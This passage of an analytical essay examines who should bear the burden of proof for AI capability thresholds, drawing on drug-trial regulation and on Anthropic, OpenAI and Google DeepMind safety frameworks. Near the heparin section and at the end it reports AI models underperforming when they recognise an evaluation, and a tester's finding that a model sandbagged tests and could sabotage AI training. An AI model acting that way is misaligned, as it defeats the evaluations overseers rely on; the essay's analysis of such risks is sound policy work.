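*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_false

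which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same rule for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. For dangerous AI models, a missed trigger is usually worse than a false one, which puts the cut-off for applying safeguards below 50%. If it is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the company must apply safeguards unless the model is at least 95.2% likely to lack the capability.

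C_missed, the average cost of a missed trigger, is much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because most dangerous models without safeguards would not lead to one. If safeguards would prevent a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, a missed trigger costs about $1 billion on average. If a false trigger costs $50 million, a missed one costs about 20 times as much.

The table applies two rules to the illustrative tests from the previous section, each starting from a 20% chance of danger. Under the first rule, the company responds only if danger is more likely than not. Under the second, it responds if the chance of danger is above the 4.8% cut-off.

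| Test and result | Chance of danger | More likely than not | Above 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, positive | 69% | Respond | Respond |
| Good, negative | 2.7% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Easy, positive | 33% | Do nothing | Respond |
| Easy, negative | 1% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Hard, positive | 91% | Respond | Respond |
| Hard, negative | 13% | Do nothing | Respond |
| Saturated, positive | 20.5% | Do nothing | Respond |
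| Saturated, negative | 9% | Do nothing | Respond |

With the good test, the two rules agree on either result, so people who favour different rules have little to argue about. With the saturated test, the company does nothing under one rule and applies safeguards under the other, whatever the model scores. The choice of which side has to prove its case therefore effectively settles, before the test is run, whether the company will apply safeguards.

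The easy test affects the decision only under the 4.8% rule, and the hard test affects it only under the more-likely-than-not rule. A company that must prove safety can therefore rely on easy tests as long as its models fail them. Critics who must prove danger need hard tests, which cost more and take longer.

### How companies word the burden

In its policy of October 2024, Anthropic put the burden on itself. Before it could keep its existing safeguards on a notably more capable model, it had to make "an affirmative case" that the model was far enough from the threshold. This case had four parts:

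- The company had to identify the most likely and consequential ways of causing harm, and argue that it had not overlooked another substantial one.
- Its tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's had to try and fail to get useful results, working with a version of the model without safety training.
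- The company had to forecast, informally, whether further training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply its level 3 safeguards and check whether the model needed level 4 safeguards. In a footnote, the company anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but it could not rule out the risk. Anthropic also had to show that the safeguards were adequate. If it could not, it would restrict deployment and further scaling.

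This policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic but left the standard vague. The company had to make a "compelling case" that a model was "unlikely" to reach the threshold, and neither term came with a number. Two executives could agree that the model had a 9% chance of reaching the threshold and still disagree about whether the company had met its burden.

The May 2025 version kept this wording and allowed another easy test, this one for the automated AI research threshold. The company could rule out that threshold by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Less than a year later, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the company could no longer use this test.

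Researchers who write safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe) give the burden a similar form. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the claim that a system is too weak to cause serious harm, even if nobody restricts it. *Safety Cases* (2024) divides it into six claims:

1. A red team, meaning testers who think like attackers, has worked out how users or the AI system could cause an unacceptable outcome.
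2. The red team has designed "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out these strategies could also do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it to do them.
4. This training reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
5. The system will go on failing the tasks as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies to compete with the users and the AI system.

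*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies this structure to hacking. It goes from ways of causing harm to proxy tasks, then to the settings in which developers run the tasks, and then to the results.

This structure is demanding because the argument fails if any claim is false. If each of the six claims were 95% likely to be true and they were independent, there would be only about a 74% chance that all were true. A false claim would leave the system's safety unproved, but it would not make the system dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a typical system of the time but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

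The proxy tasks are easy tests, so the argument fails at the third claim once models can do them. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a control argument, in which the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it from doing so.

### Objections to making companies prove safety

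The common complaint that nobody can prove a negative is partly right. Iraq was asked to prove one before the 2003 war, when it had to show that it no longer had banned weapons. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that showing an effect is exactly zero would require infinitely precise data. But researchers can rule out effects above a chosen size, and regulators can ask for that instead.

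Someone still has to set the limit. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a review of studies on genetically modified crops, notes that such limits are difficult to select for field studies of other species. Selecting one is probably harder for AI, where experts do not agree on how much help to a novice would be too much. A company that has a limit also needs to show that its testers drew out what the model can do, which was Barnett and Thiergart's main worry.

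Another objection, whose best-known proponent is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precautions can also harm people. Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to avoid actions that might cause harm. But regulation can itself cause harm, so a regulator who followed the principle strictly could not do anything. Teeling Smith (1980), in *Question of Balance*, similarly argued that doing nothing for a seriously ill patient is usually the greatest risk, but if the patient dies, people attribute the death to natural causes. The people harmed by an AI safeguard could be just as hard to identify. They might include patients who would have benefited from research that a filter slowed down.

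This objection defeats a rule that counts only the harm from missed triggers, but not the cost-based cut-off, which already includes the victims of precaution in C_false. If counting them properly reduced the cost ratio from 20 to three, the cut-off would rise to 25%, and a positive result on the saturated test would no longer justify a response. C_false also depends on the response. It is far lower for a filter that blocks some questions about viruses than for a halt to development, so a 20% chance of danger could justify the filter without justifying the halt.

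The cost ratio is a guess, but the decision often doesn't depend on its exact value. With the good test, the company should respond to a positive result and do nothing after a negative one for any ratio between about 0.4 and 36. With the saturated test, the score matters only if the ratio is between about four and ten. Below that range the company should never respond, and above it the company should always respond, so people who disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 200 can still agree on what to do.

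Disagreement about the starting probability is harder to resolve, because a saturated test barely changes anyone's estimate. Someone who starts at 3% stays below the 4.8% cut-off whatever the score, while someone who starts at 20% stays above it. Each of them can use the rule behind the cut-off to decide what to do, but the company still has to choose whose probability to use.

The most serious objection is that the company judges its own proof. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had made its case. One reader in an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated responsible scaling policy* understood their role as approving or denying a report that argued the model was below the threshold. If they chose to deploy the model, they had to share the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit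 Trust, an oversight body.

Written reasons help because outsiders can criticise them, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy includes a procedure for external review. But a burden of proof only constrains a company if someone who does not benefit from the release can decide that the company has not met it. When tests are ambiguous, an executive can approve a release without misrepresenting any result.

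### Who pays for better tests

The main practical argument for putting the burden of proof on companies is that whoever bears it will pay for better evidence. Under a proof of hazard, a company does best with weak studies. As Hothorn puts it, the smaller the sample, the more likely the claim of safety. A *Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs”* points out the same "perverse incentive" in veterinary research, where an investigator who wants to show that two treatments are equivalent does best by collecting very little data. Under a proof of safety, a small study leaves the company unable to sell its product. Drug companies face this pressure when they have to show that a medicine works.

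The worked example shows how much the choice of rule could affect a company's incentive to test. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million per model and the company starts from a 20% chance of danger. Under the 4.8% rule, a company without a useful test must always pay the $100 million. With the good test, it pays only after a positive result, which happens 26% of the time, so its average bill falls to $26 million and it should be willing to spend up to $74 million on the test. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, a company without a test pays nothing, and the good test raises its average bill to $26 million. Even if the test were free, the company would save money by not running it, leaving aside what an attack would cost the company.

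AI companies also have better access to the evidence than their critics. In Schaffer's case, the parents argued that a litigant should not have to prove facts that only the other side knows. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the law already gave parents the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation of their child. Critics usually have no comparable right to examine an unreleased model, so the parents' argument is stronger for AI than for schools.

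The incentive can fail if a company spends the money on presenting its case instead of improving its evidence. The Supreme Court had a similar concern about schools, which were already spending about $8,000 to $12,000 on each hearing. The incentive can also fail if safeguards are cheap, because the company may apply them to every model and stop testing. That protects the public from the current danger, but nobody learns whether the model is close to the next threshold, where the safeguards may be much more expensive.

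Companies can also try to make the proof easier. After the European authority reversed the burden of proof for pesticides, a group of risk assessors from the public and private sectors complained that too many harmless products would fail. They proposed measuring the loss of bees from the bottom of the confidence interval for untreated colonies instead of from their average. Noisier data on those colonies would lower the bottom of the interval and make the test easier to pass, so manufacturers would still have had the burden of proof but would have benefited from imprecise studies. In simulations by Wintermantel and colleagues with ten sites per group, 48% of pesticides that shrank colonies by 12% passed the proposed test, compared with fewer than 20% under the official one.

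Finally, a better test may not be available at any price. A pesticide manufacturer can get a more precise answer by testing more fields. An AI company whose models pass every quick test can pay for a laboratory trial, but the results may come too late for its newest model. If no test can establish safety in time, the burden of proof gives the company no reason to look for one. It can instead pay for safeguards on every model or try to change the rule.

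## Drug regulation when trials lose their power to discriminate

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. This requirement protects patients only if the evidence can distinguish a good drug from a bad one. In each of the three main cases below, the FDA either relied on a test that could not do this or had to decide whether a test had failed to do it. The FDA had better tests within about two months of the first warning in one case, but took about eight years to settle its rules in another.

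### Assay sensitivity

The simplest drug trial compares a new drug with a placebo. If the drug does better, the result itself shows that the trial could detect a difference. But doctors cannot ethically give a placebo to someone with a dangerous infection when a working antibiotic exists. A company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with an established one and tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. The statistics are the same as in a proof of safety, with the margin as the tolerable limit.

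Two drugs can give similar results in a trial because both worked or because neither did. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a trial lacks this ability, finding that a new drug is no worse than the old one is no evidence that the new drug works.

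Suppose that 60% of people with a mild infection recover within two weeks without treatment, and that an established antibiotic raises this to 80%. A company tests a new drug against the antibiotic with 800 patients in each group. The drug passes if the trial shows that its recovery rate is less than ten percentage points below the antibiotic's. A useless drug will be about 20 points worse and will almost certainly fail. But suppose careless diagnosis means that all the patients have viral colds, which antibiotics cannot treat, and 60% recover in both groups. Useless and excellent drugs then both pass about 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, so passing provides no evidence that the drug works.

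A non-inferiority trial that succeeds contains no direct evidence of its own assay sensitivity. The guideline therefore requires two kinds of indirect evidence:

- **History.** Earlier trials of similar design must have regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones. The margin cannot be larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the established drug can be relied on to show.
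- **Conduct.** The new trial must resemble the earlier ones in its patients, doses and other treatments, and the researchers must run it well.

The historical requirement cannot be met for some diseases, even though good drugs exist. Antidepressants have beaten placebos in many trials but often fail to, because many patients on placebo improve and the drugs' effects vary. Nobody can predict the minimum advantage an antidepressant will have over placebo in the next trial, so nobody can set a margin. In such cases, according to the guideline, only a result showing that the new drug is better can be interpreted.

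The company's incentives are also worse in a non-inferiority trial. When patients in a placebo trial skip their pills, a good drug looks weaker, which hurts the company. In a non-inferiority trial, skipped pills help the company by making the two drugs look more alike. Imprecise measurements still hurt it, because they widen the confidence interval and make the margin harder to meet. An AI company trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability has similar incentives, because poor elicitation helps it pass.

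The best remedy is a trial with three groups: the new drug, the old drug and a placebo. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial has assay sensitivity, meaning it can detect an effective drug, and the result for the new drug can be interpreted. The wet-lab trial of novices had no comparable third group, such as novices with an expert tutor, so it could not show directly whether eight weeks was long enough for good help to make a difference.

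### How small losses add up

Even if every trial in a series has assay sensitivity, the series can end with a drug that does nothing. In the example below, each new drug is four points worse than the one before, and each company tests against the newest drug on the market. The margin is still ten points, with 800 patients per group.

| Drug | Patients who recover | Advantage over placebo | Chance of passing against the previous drug |
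|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20 points | – |
| Second | 76% | 16 points | 83% |
| Third | 72% | 12 points | 78% |
| Fourth | 68% | 8 points | 75% |
| Fifth | 64% | 4 points | 72% |
| Sixth | 60% | None | 70% |

The sixth drug is no better than a placebo, but it has a 70% chance of passing. The guideline's limit on margins should stop the series earlier, because the fourth drug is only eight points better than placebo and so could not be used as the comparison in a trial with a ten-point margin. But none of the trials in the table includes a placebo, so nobody has measured that eight-point difference. A safer rule is to compare every new drug with the original. The third drug would then probably fail, and the fourth almost certainly would.

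Regulators may accept a new therapy as effective even if it works slightly less well than the current one. If each new therapy then becomes the standard for testing the next, these small losses can add up, a problem statisticians call "biocreep" (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010, *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*). An AI company could drift in the same way if it cleared each model by showing that it was only slightly more useful to an attacker than the previous one.

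Biocreep may be rare in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for it in 175 applications for new drugs submitted between 2002 and 2009. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) found that 43 of them included non-inferiority trials and that the FDA had approved 18 mainly on that evidence. The usual margin was ten points. Some of the comparison drugs had won approval through comparisons with another drug, but GAO found no evidence of biocreep. FDA officials told GAO that companies would normally keep using the older drug as the comparison unless the newer one had proved superior. These findings are more reassuring about the FDA's procedures than about the drugs because, as GAO also pointed out, nobody can measure biocreep without a placebo group.

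### Antibiotics for infections that usually clear up

Sinusitis, middle-ear infections and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis often go away without antibiotics, so a trial has little room to show a drug's benefit. Past trials had not established how large that benefit was. Specialists discussed the problem with the FDA in November 2002 for bronchitis and in October 2003 for sinusitis.

Even so, in April 2004 the FDA approved a new antibiotic, telithromycin (sold by its maker, Sanofi-Aventis, as Ketek), for both diseases and for pneumonia caught outside hospital. The evidence that it worked came from trials in which it did about as well as other antibiotics.

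The evidence that the drug was safe also had problems. The FDA's advisers had raised concerns about the liver, heart and eyes in 2001, so the company ran Study 3014, a safety study of about 24,000 patients at about 1,800 sites. Inspectors found serious problems at the site that had enrolled the most patients, as von Eschenbach (2007), then the FDA's commissioner, told Congress. Because the FDA does not disclose pending investigations, its advisory committee did not know about the problems when it voted in January 2003 that the drug was safe and effective. The FDA eventually decided that it could not rely on the study at all, and approved the drug based on other trials and on reports from about 3.7 million uses abroad.

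Von Eschenbach defended this decision as the result of three rigorous reviews. But the FDA had asked for a large controlled study and then accepted weaker evidence when the study failed. Reports from doctors miss many cases and have no comparison group.

A clean Study 3014 would probably still have missed the worst danger, acute liver failure. A liver specialist who later reviewed the cases estimated that it affected about one patient in 150,000. Even if all 24,000 patients had taken telithromycin, the study would have had only about a 15% chance of including at least one case.

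FDA's *Safety Synopsis for December 14-15, 2006 Ketek Advisory Committee* (2006) counted 12 cases of acute liver failure after the drug went on sale, in about 5.2 million American prescriptions by April 2006. Four of those patients died. The reporting rate was three to four times that of two other antibiotics, moxifloxacin and gatifloxacin, although differences in how readily doctors report cases may explain part of the gap.

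The uncertainty about Ketek's benefit mattered because the drug also carried risk. In December 2006 a joint panel of FDA advisers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for pneumonia but not for sinusitis or bronchitis. The panel voted 16 to 3 to keep the pneumonia use, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Would Strip Ketek of Two Indications*. On February 12, 2007, the FDA removed the other two uses from the label. John Jenkins, who directed its Office of New Drugs, called the two conditions "generally nonserious and often self-limited illnesses," as quoted in MDedge's *FDA Scraps Two Ketek Indications*.

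Pneumonia stayed on the label partly because it is a more serious disease and partly because non-inferiority trials are more informative for it. Antibiotics have a large and consistent effect on pneumonia, so researchers can set a defensible margin. The same trial design gave very little useful evidence about the same drug for the two other diseases.

The FDA then changed its general rules. In October 2007, its draft guidance recommended that sinusitis trials show superiority, for example over a placebo (FDA, 2007). The final guidance, *Antibacterial Drug Products* (FDA, 2010), concluded that nobody could define a margin for sinusitis, bronchitis flare-ups or ear infections. It also told companies to re-examine trials they had already started or finished. Any earlier FDA agreement to a trial's design might no longer hold.

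Companies bore the burden of proof throughout these eight years, but until the FDA changed its standards, they could meet it with a test that an ineffective drug might pass, so the default was approval. That default also protected drugs already on the market. Medtech Insight's *Antibiotic Efficacy Rereview Would Be Triggered Only By Safety Issues* reports that the FDA did not plan to require superiority trials for them unless a safety concern arose.

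Patients who took a risky drug for an illness that would have passed on its own were harmed most. The delay also hurt developers. The FDA rejected Replidyne's antibiotic faropenem for all four uses the company had applied for, including sinusitis and bronchitis. BioCentury's *Antibiotic resistance* observed that developers had to guess which trial designs the FDA would accept because it had not yet published guidance. A regulator that rejects an old test without naming a new one may discourage companies from developing drugs.

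### Makena

In the antibiotic cases, companies relied on trials that may have been unable to detect an ineffective drug. In the Makena case, a company argued that a trial had been unable to detect the drug's benefit.

Makena is a weekly hormone injection, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 under its accelerated approval programme, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure of benefit. In return, the company must run another trial to confirm that patients actually benefit.

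The indirect measure was the share of women who gave birth before 37 weeks. In the original trial, which ran from 1999 to 2002 with 463 women, that share was about 37% on the drug and 55% on placebo. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA based its approval on its judgement that fewer early births would probably mean fewer sick babies.

The confirmatory trial, called PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women and reported its results in 2019. This time 23% of the women on Makena and 22% of those on placebo delivered before 37 weeks. For births before 35 weeks the figures were 11.0% and 11.5%. About 5% of the babies in each group died or had serious complications.

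Covis Pharma, which acquired the drug in 2021, accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit for babies but argued that the trial should not count against the drug. Its *Briefing Materials* describe the women in PROLONG, most of whom lived outside the United States, as a much lower-risk group than those in the original trial. The company said the trial was too small to show an effect because there were fewer early births to prevent.

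This argument has a sound basis in the guideline on assay sensitivity. When a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have detected that it did. But the trial's figures can show which explanation is more likely. If Makena had reduced births before 37 weeks by about a third, as in the original trial, PROLONG would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting the effect, even though only 22% of its placebo group delivered that early. For births before 35 weeks, which were rarer, its chance of detecting a 30% reduction was only about 60%. Covis's argument was therefore reasonable for births before 35 weeks, but not for births before 37 weeks, the outcome for which the FDA had approved the drug.

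The FDA's drug centre answered Covis's other arguments similarly. It noted that the rate of early births in PROLONG's placebo group was within the normal range for American women with a previous premature birth (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). It also looked for a group of women in either trial who had benefited more than the rest, and found none. Covis offered a new analysis in which women with a more severe recent history seemed to benefit more, but the pattern did not appear when the centre applied the same analysis to a similar group in the original trial.

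At a hearing in October 2022, the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit. They voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevented early births. Pink Sheet reports a final vote of 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Covis then offered to withdraw the drug over 21 weeks, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused the delay and ended the approval on April 6, 2023.

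The burden of proof was on Makena's maker. The FDA could legally withdraw the drug because its benefit had not been confirmed, without having to show that it was useless. But the drug stayed on sale until the process ended, about four years after the null result. The FDA did not propose withdrawal until October 2020, and the procedure took another two and a half years. A rule that puts the burden on a company can therefore still favour it if the product remains available during the dispute. Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late to affect Makena.

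During those four years, pregnant women took a drug with known risks, including blood clots, and no demonstrated benefit. Withdrawing the drug could also have harmed women if it helped a group that neither trial had identified, because no other drug was approved for the same purpose. The FDA took this possibility seriously but found no evidence for it.

Approval also made better evidence harder to get. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) argue that only another placebo-controlled trial could establish a benefit, and that nobody could feasibly run one while the drug remained approved. Patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo if their doctor can prescribe the drug. Tests of AI models could run into a similar problem, because wider use of AI makes it harder to find a comparison group with no experience of it.

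### Heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. Until 2008, the official American test of its strength measured how well it stopped blood plasma from clotting. In January 2008, a children's hospital in Missouri told federal health officials that dialysis patients had been having sudden reactions, including swelling and falling blood pressure. The earliest cases dated from November 2007. Investigators traced the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, made with an active ingredient from China, and the company began a recall that month.

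The heparin had passed the required tests. In March the FDA identified a contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which is a chemically modified form of a cheap substance from animal cartilage. Like heparin, the contaminant slows clotting, so a batch could contain a lot of it and still appear strong enough.

The FDA published two new testing methods on March 6. Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy reveals the structure of the molecules in a sample, and capillary electrophoresis separates them by charge and size. Either could expose a molecule that acted like heparin but wasn't heparin. In June both became part of the official standard manufacturers had to meet.

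Manufacturers had to show that their heparin met the standard, and by default they could sell whatever passed. The doubt lasted only about two months, from the hospital's warning to the new tests, but patients were harmed in that time. By April the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths since the start of 2007 among heparin patients who had shown allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. These reports do not prove that heparin caused the deaths.

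Chemists could replace the test so quickly because they had known good and bad samples to compare, which AI developers lack. The contaminant was much cheaper than heparin, and investigators suspected that someone had added it deliberately. If so, the old test was especially vulnerable because it was public and measured only one property, which a cheat could imitate. AI developers would face the same difficulty with a model that recognises an evaluation and underperforms.

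### The Delaney Clause

Better detection can cause the opposite problem. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, barred the FDA from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists could then typically detect residues at parts per million. As their instruments improved to parts per billion and beyond, they found traces of carcinogens in foods that would have passed earlier tests.

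The FDA tried to exempt negligible risks, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that a matching clause for colour additives did not allow this, even for a dye whose lifetime cancer risk the agency had estimated at no more than one in 19 billion. Manufacturers bore the burden of proof, and the default was a ban. The rule left little doubt about when it applied, but it could deprive manufacturers and consumers of useful products for almost no gain in safety. Congress kept pesticide residues under the original clause for 38 years, then in 1996 gave them a separate standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

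An AI commitment that required safeguards if a model gave a novice *any* extra help would have the same defect, because larger and more precise studies would eventually detect some help from almost any model, including a harmless one. A trigger needs a minimum effect size for the same reason a non-inferiority trial needs a margin.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, tell it that a trial design is no longer acceptable, and withdraw an approval over the company's objections. If drug approval worked like a voluntary AI commitment, Covis would have judged its own argument that PROLONG was too small. The FDA's legal power did not make it quick, but it allowed the FDA, rather than the seller, to decide the dispute.

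Drug trials are also much easier to repeat. Researchers can give a drug to another thousand patients, and they can use decades of placebo trials to estimate how large an effect to expect. When a test misses a danger, doctors may notice the injuries and report them, as they did with telithromycin and heparin. Those injuries came one patient at a time, and the FDA could act before most users were harmed. But the first sign that an AI model is dangerous might be a mass-casualty attack.

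Finally, a drug does not change while researchers study it. Makena contained the same active substance at the same dose in 2019 as in the trial that began in 1999, so the results of a slow study still applied to the drug women were taking. An AI developer would replace its model many times during a study that long.

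## Rules that require the response unless danger is ruled out

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it works. An AI company can adopt a similar rule by promising to apply safeguards to any new model it cannot show is below a capability threshold.

A default-to-trigger rule requires the response unless the company has ruled out the trigger condition by a set deadline, usually the model's release. Let *p* be the probability, after all the tests, that the model has the dangerous capability, and let *r* be the level below which the company counts it as ruled out. The company must respond whenever *p* is at least *r*. With the cost-based cut-off from the earlier example, *r* would be about 4.8%. A rule that requires proof of danger uses a much higher level, such as 50%. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a default of this kind, a "snapback" that restored sanctions unless the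 UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

An early-warning threshold is a lower level of ability that starts preparations. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set this threshold for automated AI research at the ability to do two-to-eight-hour software tasks, the same tasks it used as its easy test. By the time a model could do them, Anthropic aimed to have its level 3 security in place or nearly in place. It would also publish an update and start testing for the research threshold itself.

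A discretionary precaution is a safeguard that a company applies when the evidence is unclear, without having promised to. If three companies get the same ambiguous result, one with a default-to-trigger rule must apply the safeguards before release. One with only an early-warning threshold must prepare them but can release the model. One that relies on discretion can do either, and can choose differently next time.

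### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy had a default-to-trigger rule from October 2024 until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 the policy's "first real test".

The main evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. The others could also use Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the internet group's and the Sonnet 4 group's was 1.70 times, but every participant made critical errors.

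Anthropic concluded that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the danger. This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86.

The trial was even worse at showing that a model was dangerous. The internet group averaged 25%, so a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and no model could have reached a ratio of five. A company that had to act only on proof of danger would never have had to act on this trial's results, however capable its model was.

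Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as confirming it. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the threshold of 27. A multiple-choice virology test was already saturated, since the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the average expert.

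Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's method called for more evaluation. The company kept it under the existing safeguards anyway, relying partly on the trial and partly on expert testers, who found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. So even under a rule that requires the response unless danger is ruled out, the company still decides how much evidence is enough to rule it out.

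Anthropic described its decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as both required and voluntary. Its announcement said that the policory required them for any model it had not yet found to be far enough below a threshold. The announcement also called the step proactive and said that the policy allowed Anthropic to err on the side of caution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were needed. Anthropic therefore chose the safeguards early, but its policy would have required them anyway, because by the release date it could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

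### Precautions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, though no rule required it. Its ChatGPT Agent could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry despite having no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

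The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 had averaged 1.5. On a test of virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models. Experts who tried it thought its mistakes could still set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

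OpenAI acted mainly because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High. Each recent gain looked minor, but together the gains could push a model over the threshold. This is the same worry as biocreep in drug trials, where small losses in effectiveness can add up to a useless drug.

Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can recommend deeper research. OpenAI set no default if that research is also inconclusive. It did promise to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, which is an early-warning rule. The framework did not require OpenAI to apply those safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, but the company chose to.

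Google DeepMind has a formal early-warning line called an alert threshold. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a revised model might reach the Critical Capability Level within a few months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. In August it reported that another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's policy required it to assess how close each model was to the critical level and draw up a response plan, but an alert alone did not require the full safeguards.

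### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each matched to a skill that past severe attacks had required. A model had to pass all three to be High, but passing them did not prove that it was High. Earlier models had failed at least one of the tests.

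GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for the previous model. But it solved none of the challenges in another set of multi-stage scenarios run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability and applied its safeguards against misuse, in effect following a default-to-trigger rule that its framework did not contain.

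OpenAI took the opposite approach to a related condition. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, its framework lists safeguards against theft and misuse. For large-scale use inside the company, it adds safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developers' wishes. OpenAI said it meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no robust test for this ability. It decided, based on substitute tests and expert judgement, that the model lacked this ability.

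The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it argues that the High rating should have been enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards. If the group is right, OpenAI may also have broken California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

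Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the watchdog also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous. OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

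The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. The list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI relied on the words "in conjunction with", which appear in the neighbouring column that describes the risk. OpenAI can fairly answer that the safeguards are there to address that risk. But the framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims a company can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI should have made this argument in a formal safeguards report and could not use it as a reason to avoid writing one. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report.

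In July 2025, an online review of an earlier OpenAI launch, *ChatGPT Agent*, had already complained that the capabilities that triggered misalignment safeguards were ambiguous and that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy.

The substitute tests were weak evidence too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed in question-and-answer tests. The model also outperformed human experts at sabotaging AI training in simple sandboxed tasks. Apollo warned that such gains could reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

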